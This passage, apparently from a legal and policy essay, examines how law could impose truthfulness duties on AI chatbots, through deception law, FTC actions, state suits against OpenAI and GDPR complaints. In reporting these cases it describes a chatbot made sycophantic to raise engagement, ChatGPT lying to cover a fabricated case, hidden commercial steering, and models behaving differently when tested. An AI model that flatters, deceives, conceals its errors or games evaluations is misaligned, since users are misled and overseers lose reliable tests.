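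The case against rules on models' output is also strong. A ban on one leaflet leaves other people free to print the same claim, whereas an order to a major provider can remove a claim from millions of conversations at once. There are only a few such providers, so officials could also pressure them quietly. People also use models to write their own speeches and letters, so a rule about a model's output would affect a campaigner who asks for help with a leaflet. Every chatbot might refuse to help the Minnesota Voters Alliance state its case, for example.

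Officials already disagree about what a truthful model would say. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and the order treated certain ideas about race and sex as distortions of the truth. A government has more freedom to set such conditions as a customer than as a regulator. But if a regulator had power over every model, whichever party won the next election could use it to impose its own view of the truth.

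Even an honest regulator would make mistakes, and when most answers are true, it could wrongly flag more true answers than it catches false ones. Suppose it reviews 10,000 answers about an election, of which 2% are false, and judges 95% of both true and false answers correctly. It would catch 190 false answers and wrongly flag 490 true ones.

- False answers it flags: 200 × 0.95 = 190
- True answers it flags: 9,800 × 0.05 = 490

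About 72% of the answers it flagged would be true. If it checked only answers that users had complained about, and half of those were false, the figure would fall to 5%. But complaints come from political opponents as well as puzzled voters, as happened in Ohio.

The error rate depends mostly on the kind of statement. A reviewer who checks a polling hour against the official list will almost never be wrong, but two fair-minded reviewers might disagree indefinitely about "taxpayer-funded abortion". Stricter rules for AI than for people therefore seem justified for facts with an authoritative public source, particularly if the penalty is a correction and a court can review it quickly. For disputed political claims, the arguments that defeated Ohio's law apply at least as strongly to AI, because a wrong decision would spread further.

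A model can often avoid taking sides in a dispute by attributing the claim. If a user asks whether a felon on supervised release may vote in Minnesota, the model could answer that state law allows it and that one group believes the law is unconstitutional. A regulator could check both parts of that answer without deciding whether the law is constitutional. However, the model still has to choose whom to quote, and a developer could slant that choice without including any false statements.

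## Consumer deception law, which does not require intent

An answer that misleads through its selection of facts can break consumer protection law even if every sentence in it is true and nobody meant to deceive. The main American statute is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which forbids "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Only the FTC can enforce it, and it covers most businesses, though other regulators supervise banks. Every state has a similar statute. The state's attorney general can enforce it, and customers can often sue under it themselves.

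### The three-part test

The FTC set out its test in a policy statement in 1983, and courts have generally followed it. A company's claim, omission or practice is deceptive if

1. it is likely to mislead consumers,
2. those consumers are acting reasonably in the circumstances, and
3. it is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what they buy or do.

If a company aims its advertising at a particular group, such as teenagers or people with a disease, the FTC asks how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

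None of the three parts refers to what the company knew or wanted. An honest belief is therefore no defence, although it was one for the tramway directors in *Derry v Peek*. Sayyed (2026), a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, writes in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* that the irrelevance of motive is well settled. Free Press (2026), a media-policy group, adds that the FTC doesn't have to find a particular customer whom the claim deceived. The law can be this strict because its usual remedy is an order to stop, which customers need just as much when the company made an innocent mistake.

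Fault matters more when the FTC seeks money. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2021, the agency can usually win compensation for customers only if the company broke a specific rule, or if a reasonable person would have known that the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. A company that breaches an existing order also faces civil penalties. A company that misleads customers innocently, and for the first time, may therefore pay nothing unless it agrees to pay in a settlement.

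The FTC judges an advertisement by its overall impression. In the 1980s Kraft advertised that it made each of its cheese slices from five ounces of milk, and stressed how much calcium children need. The milk figure was true, but processing removed about 30% of the calcium. The FTC found that the advertisements implied a slice had as much calcium as five ounces of milk, and a federal appeals court upheld its decision in 1992. Kraft would have won under the literal test in *Bronston*. But the FTC may find an implied claim from the advertisement alone only if the claim is reasonably clear on its face. Otherwise, as Sayyed explains, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey of how consumers understood the words.

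Advertisers also need evidence before they make a factual claim. A seller who advertises that a device "cuts heating bills by 20%" implies that he has a reasonable basis for the figure. If he guessed, he has misled his customers about the evidence, even if the guess turns out to be right. How much evidence he needs depends on the claim and on the harm it would do if false. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the makers of POM pomegranate juice needed at least one randomised clinical trial to support their claims about preventing and treating disease.

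### Suits by competitors

The Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, lets a business sue over false or misleading "commercial advertising or promotion" that reduces its sales or damages its reputation. Customers can't sue under it. The plaintiff doesn't have to prove intent either, though evidence of deliberate deceit can make the case easier to win.

Courts presume that a literally false advertisement misled buyers. In 1982 Coca-Cola, which sold a rival orange juice, challenged a Tropicana commercial in which an athlete squeezed an orange straight into a carton. Tropicana actually heated its juice and sometimes froze it before packing. An appeals court found the scene literally false, so Coca-Cola didn't need a survey to show what viewers understood.

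If an advertisement is literally true but misleading, the plaintiff normally has to prove that it misled a substantial share of its audience. Suppose a lender's rival shows the lender's advertisement to 200 people and a version without the disputed wording to 200 others. In the first group, 46% think the loan is among the cheapest, compared with 18% in the second.

- Share misled by the wording: 46% − 18% = 28%

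Courts have often accepted a net figure of around 20% as substantial. The plaintiff must also prove materiality. In Pizza Hut's suit over Papa John's slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", the appeals court agreed that the slogan became misleading when it ran beside advertisements comparing the two chains' sauce and dough. Pizza Hut still lost because it hadn't shown that the claim influenced consumers' purchasing decisions.

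The same division would apply to an AI company that advertises a hallucination rate of 2%. If its own tests found 12%, the claim is literally false. If the 2% is accurate but comes from a set of easy questions, a competitor would probably need a survey to show that buyers took it as the rate for everyday use.

### False claims about AI products

Most American enforcement so far has concerned what companies told customers about their AI, and has relied mainly on the duty to have evidence for such claims. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service's output matched a human lawyer's work, and had employed no lawyers to check it. The FTC did not need to identify a customer who had lost a lawsuit because of a bad document. An order of January 2025 required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and to tell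 people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the limits of its legal features. The order also bars the company from claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

Workado advertised that its detector could recognise AI-written text with 98% accuracy. According to the FTC, the company had trained the model to classify academic writing but sold it for all kinds of text, and independent tests on general text found it 53% accurate, hardly better than chance. The FTC's August 2025 order required no payment, but it bars Workado from making claims about the detector's accuracy without reliable evidence. Workado must also keep that evidence, email its customers about the settlement and report to the FTC on its compliance.

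A truthful test result can support a false claim if the test covered an easier task than the one customers have. Providers risk making such a claim when they advertise a model's accuracy based on its recall of well-known facts but sell it for medical or legal questions.

The FTC has also acted over claims about facial recognition, weapons screening and the income buyers could earn with a conversational AI product, as the digital-rights groups Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) note in a joint comment. It has since pulled back in some areas. Mondaq reports that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the FTC to review its investigations and past orders for any that unduly burden AI innovation. That December, the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, whose writing tool could generate customer reviews with details the user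 had never supplied. The original complaint against Rytr concerned what its product wrote, while DoNotPay and Workado had made unsupported claims about their products.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports Iowa's allegations that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt others or kill themselves. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in their parents.

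According to People's Daily Online's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states also accuse OpenAI of making ChatGPT overly agreeable and having it simulate compassion so that users would trust it and spend more time with it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, on the deception claim: "OpenAI claims ChatGPT is safe while it's giving dangerous medical advice".

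OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. No court has yet ruled on the states' claims. The amounts at stake could be large, since Meta agreed in August 2026 to an $18 billion settlement of claims by nearly every state over its social media platforms.

The states can use ChatGPT's harmful answers as evidence that OpenAI's claims about the product were false. They don't have to prove that each answer was an advertisement, or that anyone at OpenAI knew about the answers. OpenAI could argue that "safe" is puffery, but that argument seems weak for a product that people ask about drugs and suicide, because the FTC normally presumes that safety claims matter to buyers.

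Deciding how many bad answers would make the word "safe" false is harder. A carmaker who calls a car safe doesn't promise that nobody will die in it. If one conversation in a million goes badly wrong, a court would have to decide whether reasonable parents understood OpenAI to be promising a lower rate. The states' argument about design may be stronger, because a company that deliberately made its chatbot more agreeable at the expense of safety would have to explain that decision as well as its error rate.

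Florida brought a similar suit in June 2026 against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026) accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings. Deception law doesn't require proof of concealment or suppression, though such proof could affect the penalties and would help with other claims. EPIC, a privacy group, reports that Florida also wants the court to declare the sale of ChatGPT in the state a public nuisance and to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting it as safe.

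### Statement C

In Statement C, a lender's chatbot itself creates the false impression by never mentioning that the loan it is selling is the most expensive on the market, much as a human salesman might. The statement involves no claim about AI.

If the customer asked whether the loan was good value and the chatbot described only its attractions, the answer is likely to mislead her, which satisfies the first part of the test. The second part is met if she reasonably expects the lender's chatbot to know how the loan's price compares. An experienced mortgage broker might understand that a lender praises its own loans, but the test concerns the customers the lender actually serves. Cost is clearly material to a borrower. The lender would probably lose, whether it had trained the chatbot to avoid discussing the price or the model had left it out by accident.

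The result would probably change if she had asked only about the arrangement fee. In a 1984 case about tractors that could spray hot fuel at their drivers, the FTC decided that silence about a danger was not deceptive by itself, though it could be unfair. Unfairness requires a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits. A borrower can compare other lenders' prices, so it would be hard to call the lender's silence unfair.

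A rival lender might prefer to sue under the Lanham Act, but it would have to show that private answers to individual customers amount to "commercial advertising or promotion". It would also need a consumer survey, since nothing in the answer is literally false, and a survey would be difficult because the chatbot may never have given two customers the same answer. A regulator could demand the lender's logs, draw a random sample of conversations and ask consumers what they understood from each one. That would be expensive for a single sale but not for a chatbot that talks to a million borrowers.

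### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply deception law to how developers shape a general-purpose model's answers. The proposal began with Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, which also created the Justice Department's task force against state AI laws. According to the FTC (2026), President Trump directed the agency to address state laws that require companies to alter the "truthful outputs of AI models".

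The FTC's two commissioners unanimously approved the draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on 7 July. The public had until 31 July to comment. The Federal Register still listed the statement as a proposal at the end of August, and the FTC had apparently not issued a final version by early December. Even a final version would only announce how the FTC intends to enforce existing law. The law firm BCLP calls policy statements the least binding form of guidance and finds it curious that the FTC asked for comments on one.

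The FTC's argument has five steps.

1. AI companies have represented, explicitly and implicitly, that their systems aim for "the best output possible given technological and resource constraints".
2. Consumers trust these systems with questions about health, money and relationships, and accept the answers without checking them more than 90% of the time.
3. They therefore reasonably expect a system to pursue their own objective, which normally includes accuracy, unless the company tells them otherwise.
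4. A company that steers the system towards some other objective without telling them is likely to be deceiving them, whatever its motive.
5. A state law that requires such steering conflicts with Section 5, and federal law overrides it to that extent.

The law firm Steptoe quotes the FTC's main example, a developer who secretly trains a model to distort factual answers "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices'". A developer might also steer a model's answers because of public pressure or its own policy preferences.

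Hallucinations are exempt because the FTC attributes them to the limits of the technology. This follows from the first step of the argument. If a company has promised only to aim for the best answer, a deliberate distortion makes that promise false, but an accidental error doesn't. Consumer deception law doesn't require intent, and the company's intention matters here only because the promise was about what it intended.

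A company can avoid liability by telling users that its system puts certain objectives ahead of what they ask for. Inside Privacy, a legal blog, notes that companies can't bury this disclosure in the terms of service. It has to be prominent enough to change what users expect.

The last step is aimed mainly at Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act, which legislators amended in 2026. The FTC reads the Act as requiring companies to avoid output that could lead to a disparate impact, meaning a result that disadvantages a protected group even if nobody intended it. For example, a lender might remove applicants' home districts from the data its model uses to predict loan repayment, because the district works as a stand-in for race. If the predictions become slightly less accurate, the FTC might say that the state had made the lender deceive whoever relies on the predictions.

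### The case for the proposal

The best argument for the proposal is that users can't detect steering. A person who asks a chatbot to compare two flights sees one answer and can't tell what the model would have recommended without the operator's instructions. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), a comment from a national-security think tank, argues that the integrity of AI systems becomes a consumer protection issue as people rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance.

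Sayyed, who criticises most of the draft, agrees that consumers deserve to know when a system pursues objectives materially different from those they reasonably expect. He also supports the FTC's insistence on prominent disclosure and its distinction between steering and hallucination. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, agrees with the FTC about the free-speech problems in some state laws but urges it to be restrained about its own powers.

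### Objections and replies

ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that there is no neutral model for a developer to depart from. A freshly trained model only imitates patterns in text, and developers have to work hard to make it accurate. Some questions also have no best answer. When the law firm asked three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century, all of them chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King, but ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford. A developer who trains a model to stop flattering users might be overriding what users want or making the answers more accurate, and the draft gives no way to tell which.

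The objection is strong against a general standard of accuracy but much weaker against particular distortions. The models in Wu and colleagues' experiment recommended overpriced sponsored flights, and we can see that this served the sponsor at the traveller's expense without a theory of neutrality. Sayyed suggests confining the FTC's theory to verifiable facts, such as whether a system consulted the sources it claimed to use or followed a stated constraint.

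The FTC's treatment of bias removal as a loss of accuracy is also weak. ZwillGen points to early facial recognition, which worked well on white men and badly on many other people because the training pictures were mostly of white men. Correcting that bias made it more accurate overall. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* makes the same point about AI systems in general. Removing bias can still reduce accuracy, as it might for the lender that removes the home district, so somebody would have to measure the effect each time.

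Viewpoint discrimination is the most serious constitutional problem. The draft's examples of steering include "equity" and "left-wing ideology", but it exempts limits imposed for cybersecurity and refusals to produce speech the First Amendment doesn't protect. Sayyed observes that an undisclosed safety refusal also steers a user away from her objective. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask readers to imagine the FTC ordering newspapers to change their editorial practices, or carry a warning, because they put ideology before accuracy. They add that a later Commission could apply the same theory to model outputs about vaccines or the climate. After *Alvarez*, a general interest in accurate speech would not be enough to justify such regulation.

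The FTC could partly answer the objection by rewriting the rule to cover hidden steering towards any material objective, including right-wing ones. The comparison with newspapers also suggests a better place to draw the line. The FTC can't punish a newspaper for its politics, but it has long treated secretly paid endorsements as deceptive. Whether someone paid for a recommendation is a question of fact, whereas officials would have to make a political judgment to decide that a model's history is ideological. The theory is therefore strongest for commercial steering, although the draft focuses on ideology.

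The disclosure remedy has a similar weakness. The government can generally require companies to disclose information that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", but a developer who thinks its model is fair would have to announce that it puts ideology ahead of accuracy. The three digital-rights groups would rather have developers publish their system prompts, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. They cite a 2026 study in which 89% of participants supported some disclosure of this kind. The text already exists, so publishing it would not require developers to admit to anything. Publication would reveal an instruction to favour a sponsor's flights, but not a preference trained into the model.

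Critics also doubt that the FTC has this authority. The three groups argue that Section 5 covers what companies claim about their products, not the content of expressive products. TechFreedom (2026), a technology-policy group, argues that the FTC has mostly avoided First Amendment trouble by keeping to commercial speech. These arguments are persuasive for a general chatbot that answers a question about history, but they go too far if they would also protect the chatbot in statement C, whose answers are sales talk. Much the same is true of a product recommendation that a chatbot provider is paid to make.

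The claim to override state law is weaker still. A policy statement doesn't have the force of law. To create binding duties for the whole industry, the FTC must follow a slower procedure set by Congress, with hearings and court review. Sayyed also finds a flaw in the FTC's logic. If prominent disclosure prevents deception, a company can satisfy both governments by obeying Colorado's law and telling its users that it does so. State and federal law then conflict only if the state forbids the disclosure.

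Finally, the FTC hasn't shown that steering has deceived anyone. Techdirt's *The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (2026) argues that the agency identifies no false advertisement or misled consumer. Sayyed notes that the agency's main evidence that companies distort facts is a news report about one employee's remarks. PPC Land traces the 90% figure to a magazine column about research by Anthropic. The figure shows that people rely on AI answers, but they might still expect a system to balance accuracy against safety, legality and tone.

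The FTC does not have to prove actual deception, only that a practice is likely to mislead. But some of the advertising it quotes, such as "Meet your thinking partner", is too vague to prove what customers expect. The FTC would need to ask them, which it could do by surveying users of each major chatbot. It can also order companies to explain how they train their models. A survey might well find that people expect safety limits but not hidden advertising, which would support a narrower rule than the one the FTC proposed.

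### Ordinary errors

The exemption for hallucinations makes the FTC's theory much narrower than a duty of truthfulness. The table compares it with existing deception law.

| Answer | Existing deception law | Proposed theory of steering |
|---|---|---|
| A lender trains its chatbot to avoid saying that its loan is expensive | Probably deceptive if the customer asked about value | Deceptive unless the lender discloses the objective |
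| A shop's chatbot invents a refund policy | Probably deceptive, because it misstates the seller's own terms | Exempt |
| A general chatbot gets a historical date wrong | Usually not deceptive, unless the provider oversold its accuracy | Exempt |
| A developer secretly trains a general chatbot to distort history | Depends on what the developer told customers | Deceptive |

The FTC exempts hallucinations from a theory about hidden objectives, but an invented refund, as in statement B, can still mislead customers in the ordinary way. A shop therefore shouldn't read the exemption as permission to let its chatbot make up refund policies.

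The line between error and steering is also less clear than the FTC assumes because, as ZwillGen points out, developers choose how readily a model guesses when it is unsure. Suppose a developer wanted publicity from high scores on the usual tests and tuned its model to guess more, knowing that users would get worse answers. It would have designed the model, in a phrase that ZwillGen quotes from the draft, "to intentionally produce a worse output in service of another objective". But the FTC would probably still call the resulting errors hallucinations.

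## What a legal duty of truthfulness for AI could require

Hardly any law against falsehood applies when a chatbot gives the wrong date for a battle and nobody loses money or reputation as a result. A general duty of truthfulness would cover that error. No country seems to have adopted one, but several have rules that impose part of such a duty. Two groups of researchers, both largely at Oxford, have worked out what a fuller duty might require.

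### Negligent falsehoods

Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid what they call negligent falsehoods. A statement is a negligent falsehood if

1. it is unacceptably likely to be false, and
2. an AI system could feasibly have recognised this at the time.

The first condition refers to likelihood because the people who judge a statement won't always know the truth. The acceptable risk depends on the subject and on how confident the statement sounds. "The train leaves at 2.10" may fail even if it is 60% likely to be right, while "I think it leaves at 2.10, but check" may pass.

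The second condition works much like the reasonable person standard in negligence law. Evaluators would compare the statement with what other current AI systems would produce in the same situation. In one of the paper's examples, a chatbot that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one type, UVB. The claim is negligent if nearly all other sales chatbots would describe the hats more accurately or answer "I don't know". The chatbot's own capability doesn't matter, because companies could otherwise excuse falsehoods by using weak models. English judges took the same view of people in 1837, when they held a man liable for a badly built haystack that had burned down his neighbour's cottages, even though he argued that he had used his best judgment.

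This comparison doesn't work if every company in a market has the same reason to exaggerate. Evans and colleagues therefore suggest an alternative, in which evaluators score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1 and train a set of benchmark AI systems to predict those scores. A statement is then negligent if

G < t and B < t

where G is the evaluators' score, B is the benchmark systems' score and t is the required threshold. Suppose t is 0.7 and a chatbot reports that an accountant has a conviction for theft. The evaluators check the court records and give the claim 0.01. If the chatbot had no source, the benchmark systems might give it 0.2, so the claim is negligent. If the chatbot had read an official register that contained a mistake, they might give it 0.95, and the provider would not be at fault.

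Evans and colleagues leave out intent because a system's beliefs are hard to check, and a developer who wanted to deceive people could make them harder to check. They also leave out harm, because evaluators would have to trace a statement's effects long after the conversation, and people who never discover that they were deceived can't report it.

The drawback is that a deliberate falsehood and a careless one count as the same breach, though Evans and colleagues would make penalties rise steeply the further a claim is from the truth. The law treats people who lie very differently from people who are careless, and severely punishing a company should still require evidence that somebody there knew about the falsehood. The difference between lying and carelessness matters much less if the remedy is an order to fix the model.

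Half-truths are a bigger gap, because the standard almost never requires a system to volunteer a fact. The lender's chatbot in statement C could leave out that its loan is the most expensive on the market. Evans and colleagues rely on follow-up questions to address this. A customer could ask, "Would a knowledgeable third party think that you have misled me?", and a false answer would itself be a negligent falsehood. But she would have to suspect something first, and even the lawyer in *Bronston* didn't ask the follow-up question.

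### Who would judge

Evans and colleagues propose certifiers, who would test a system before its release, and adjudicators, who would rule on statements that users report afterwards. Either the industry or the state could set up these bodies.

To certify with 95% confidence that a system states negligent falsehoods on fewer than one question in 1,000, a certifier would have to ask about 3,000 questions and find no negligent falsehoods, because 0.999^3,000 ≈ 5%. The questions must also resemble those of real users, and a system that behaves differently with testers could pass and then mislead customers. Adjudicators work from real conversations, which avoids both problems, but they see only errors that somebody noticed. Evans and colleagues suggest also searching a new system's first few hundred conversations for falsehoods, if the users agree.

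They doubt that any system can avoid every negligent falsehood when testers deliberately provoke it. For such tests, they suggest that a system should at least never lie to cover up an earlier mistake. A tester could provoke an error, ask follow-up questions and see whether the system admits it. ChatGPT would have failed this test in *Mata v. Avianca*, where it assured a lawyer that a case it had made up was real.

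The evaluators could be a small group of experts, a large decentralised group like Wikipedia's editors, or other AI systems. Software would check most statements at low cost, leaving money for expert panels and published reasons in the few full investigations. Unlike most court judgments, rulings would often be provisional, and evaluators would keep reviewing them. In 2021 Evans and colleagues could assume that human experts would outperform AI on almost any question. That assumption is no longer safe in some fields, so evaluators may need AI systems to check other AI systems, and someone would have to certify the systems that do the checking.

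The main concern in "Truthful AI" is that political interests could take over the evaluating bodies and use them for propaganda or censorship, or that an honest consensus could harden until no AI system was allowed to question it. The paper therefore proposes penalising only egregious untruths and letting a system state any view with suitable caveats. A system could even say that the Earth seems flat, provided it added that nearly every scientist disagrees. This protects unpopular opinions from a well-meaning evaluator, but much less from a politically controlled one, which can still decide which statements sound too confident. Appeals to an independent court would probably help more.

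### Careless speech

Wachter and colleagues worry less about glaring falsehoods than about small ones. They define careless speech as output that sounds plausible, helpful and confident but contains inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. Experts can miss such errors as easily as beginners. They draw on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of "bullshit" as speech meant to affect listeners, made without concern for whether it is true. Wachter and colleagues expect millions of slightly wrong and oversimplified answers to gradually degrade science, education and the knowledge that people in a democracy share.

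They surveyed EU law and found nothing that fits this harm well. Laws on harmful speech protect people's safety, reputation, privacy and equal treatment, and a slightly wrong summary of a historical debate usually damages none of these. The few duties to tell the truth apply mostly in fields such as science, education, archives and libraries.

Wachter and colleagues also looked at product and platform law, where the prospects for a duty of truthfulness have since worsened. The European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. New EU product liability rules cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, but people can claim compensation under them only for injury, damaged property and lost data.

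A German case from 2013 has been described as the most promising precedent. When people searched for a businessman's name, Google's autocomplete suggested adding "Scientology" and "fraud", and the Federal Court of Justice held that Google could be liable for its software's suggestions. The case is a good precedent for treating generated words as the company's own. It is less helpful on harm, because the suggestions threatened the businessman's reputation, while careless speech often injures no identifiable person.

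The proposed duty would bind providers of general-purpose models and of commercial products built on them. Providers would have to minimise careless speech, align their models with reliable sources through open and democratic processes, and make it a design goal to draw on varied and representative sources.

This duty addresses a larger harm than the negligence standard does, but Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that the harm is much harder to measure. A court can more easily decide whether a chatbot invented a conviction than whether it has made everyone's knowledge of the French Revolution more uniform. Variety can also conflict with accuracy when most sources are wrong. The duty would be easier to enforce if it required specific steps, such as checking that a cited source supports the claim and telling users where good sources disagree.

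### Accuracy duties already in force

#### Europe

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rule covers only information about identifiable people, so it could apply to the made-up conviction attributed to the accountant but not to a wrong date for a battle.

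In April 2024 noyb, a privacy group founded by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, complained to Austria's regulator that ChatGPT's hallucinations broke the GDPR (Fortune, 2024). ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for Schrems, who says OpenAI told him it was impossible to stop this. According to noyb's case log, *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, the Austrian regulator decided that it was not solely responsible, and the complaint moved to Ireland, where OpenAI has its European base. The complaint was still pending in late 2025.

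The group's second case is more serious. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it falsely replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year sentence. Euronews (2025) reported that the answer correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, which made the rest easier to believe. In its *Complaint* (2025), noyb asked Norway's regulator to act under the accuracy principle. The group wants an order to delete the output and fine-tune the model (train it further) so that it stops producing such errors. The Irish regulator took the lead on this complaint too, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026.

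Under the GDPR, accuracy depends on what the data are for, so the main legal dispute is about purpose. A provider could argue that its model exists to produce plausible text and that nobody promised it would be factual. A task force of European regulators was unconvinced in May 2024, because it thought users were likely to take ChatGPT's output as accurate and that the accuracy principle applied in any case.

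Correction is also technically difficult. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a Dutch complaint about access to training data. OpenAI explained that its training data has no index of people. It could search for a specific identifier, such as an email address, but that would not find every mention of the person. It offered to filter the complainant's verified details out of future training. Such a filter wouldn't help Holmen much, because when a model has made up an accusation, there may be no false record to remove, and the provider has to change what the model writes.

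As of March 2026, only Italy's regulator had imposed a fine over ChatGPT's launch, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026). It fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, mainly over the company's legal basis for using personal data, its lack of transparency and its failure to check users' ages. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025) also lists a breach of the accuracy principle. The Court of Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, a legal analysis of the judgment, the court did not rule on the merits but held that the Italian regulator had lost its power to decide the case once OpenAI had an Irish base.

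Pressure other than fines has worked better. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age check and a way to opt out of training, though none of these changes made ChatGPT's answers more accurate.

#### China

China came close to requiring accurate output. Its internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, but weakened nearly every provision about truth before publishing the final rules in July. The final rules have applied since 15 August 2023.

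| Subject | April draft | Final measures |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Content must be true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable |
| Training data | Providers must guarantee that it is true and accurate | Providers must take effective measures to make it more so |
| Bad output that users report | Retrain the model within three months so that it doesn't recur | Stop and correct illegal content promptly, with no fixed deadline for retraining |
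| Penalty | Where no other law set one, fines of up to 100,000 yuan (about $14,000) | Whatever other laws provide |

No provider could have met the draft's requirement for output, because every language model makes mistakes. The final rule requires effort, so a provider can comply even if its model makes mistakes.

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China took a similar approach in a case reported in January 2026. A chatbot had given a user false information about a university and then promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if the information was wrong. The court rejected his claim against the chatbot's provider. It held that the promise did not bind the provider, and that providers must warn users and take reasonable measures to improve accuracy but do not have to guarantee it. This is more lenient than *Moffatt*, though Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares.

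#### American government purchases

Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), applies only to models that federal agencies buy. These models must be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis" and must acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A vendor that breaks these terms and doesn't fix the problem in a reasonable time can lose the contract and have to pay for removing its model. The order gives the public no right to sue, so a citizen misinformed by an agency's chatbot has no claim under it.

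The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies to put these terms in all new contracts for language models and to update their purchasing policies by 11 March 2026. Military and intelligence systems are exempt, and the guidance lapses in December 2027 unless the office renews it. Agencies should label the requirements as material to payment. A vendor that knowingly billed the government for a model that violated them might therefore face a suit under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government.

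The Department of Energy's letter of the same title (2026) turns the order's demand for truthful answers into duties a vendor can meet. The vendor warrants that it used "reasonably designed processes to promote factual, grounded outputs", documents where the system is unreliable, and corrects repeated errors at its own expense after the department reports them. The department sets minimum accuracy levels for the task and can withhold payment.

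The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, initially took a stricter line. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the truthfulness principle, but the June version required them to "ensure" compliance (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). Big technology companies objected strongly to the revised draft, including to its unbiased-AI principles, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026).

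The agency issued its clause on 1 October, before formal rulemaking and with some changes that commenters had asked for (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The effective date was 19 October (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Later that month, the Pentagon sent guidance on the order to its own buyers (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). These terms are so new that no public dispute over the truth of a model's answers seems to have arisen under them yet.

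### Five candidate duties

A legislature that wanted a broader duty could choose among five, or combine them.

| Duty | Legal ancestor | What the accuser must prove | Who must comply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Don't assert what the model represents as false | Perjury; fraud | The statement contradicts the model's answers to neutral questions, its logs or its internal signals | The provider, or a deployer whose instructions caused the falsehood | Weak evidence about any single answer; doesn't cover guesses |
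| Avoid negligent falsehoods | Negligence; negligent misrepresentation | The statement was probably false, and comparable systems would have avoided it | The provider or deployer, depending on who caused the error | Somebody has to decide what is true; half-truths escape |
| Meet a measured accuracy level | Product standards; contractual warranties | The system failed a test that represents its real use | The provider, or the deployer of a specialised product | Providers can tune a model to the test or have it decline to answer; victims get no remedy |
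| Disclose uncertainty and steering | Half-truth rules; advertising law | The provider or deployer had a signal of doubt, or a hidden objective, that users didn't see | The provider for training, the deployer for its instructions | Users ignore routine warnings |
| Correct on notice | Newspaper retractions; the GDPR; search-engine liability | Somebody identified the falsehood with evidence, and the system repeated it | Whoever can change the output, usually the provider | Doesn't cover errors that nobody reports; invites false complaints |

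The duties would apply differently to statement A, the model's made-up claim that an accountant had a conviction. A ban on asserting what the model internally represents as false probably wouldn't cover the claim, because the model most likely had no information about his record and guessed. The negligence standard would cover it from the first time the model made it. A duty to correct would help the accountant only after he found out and complained. A required accuracy level would make such errors rarer but not prevent them all.

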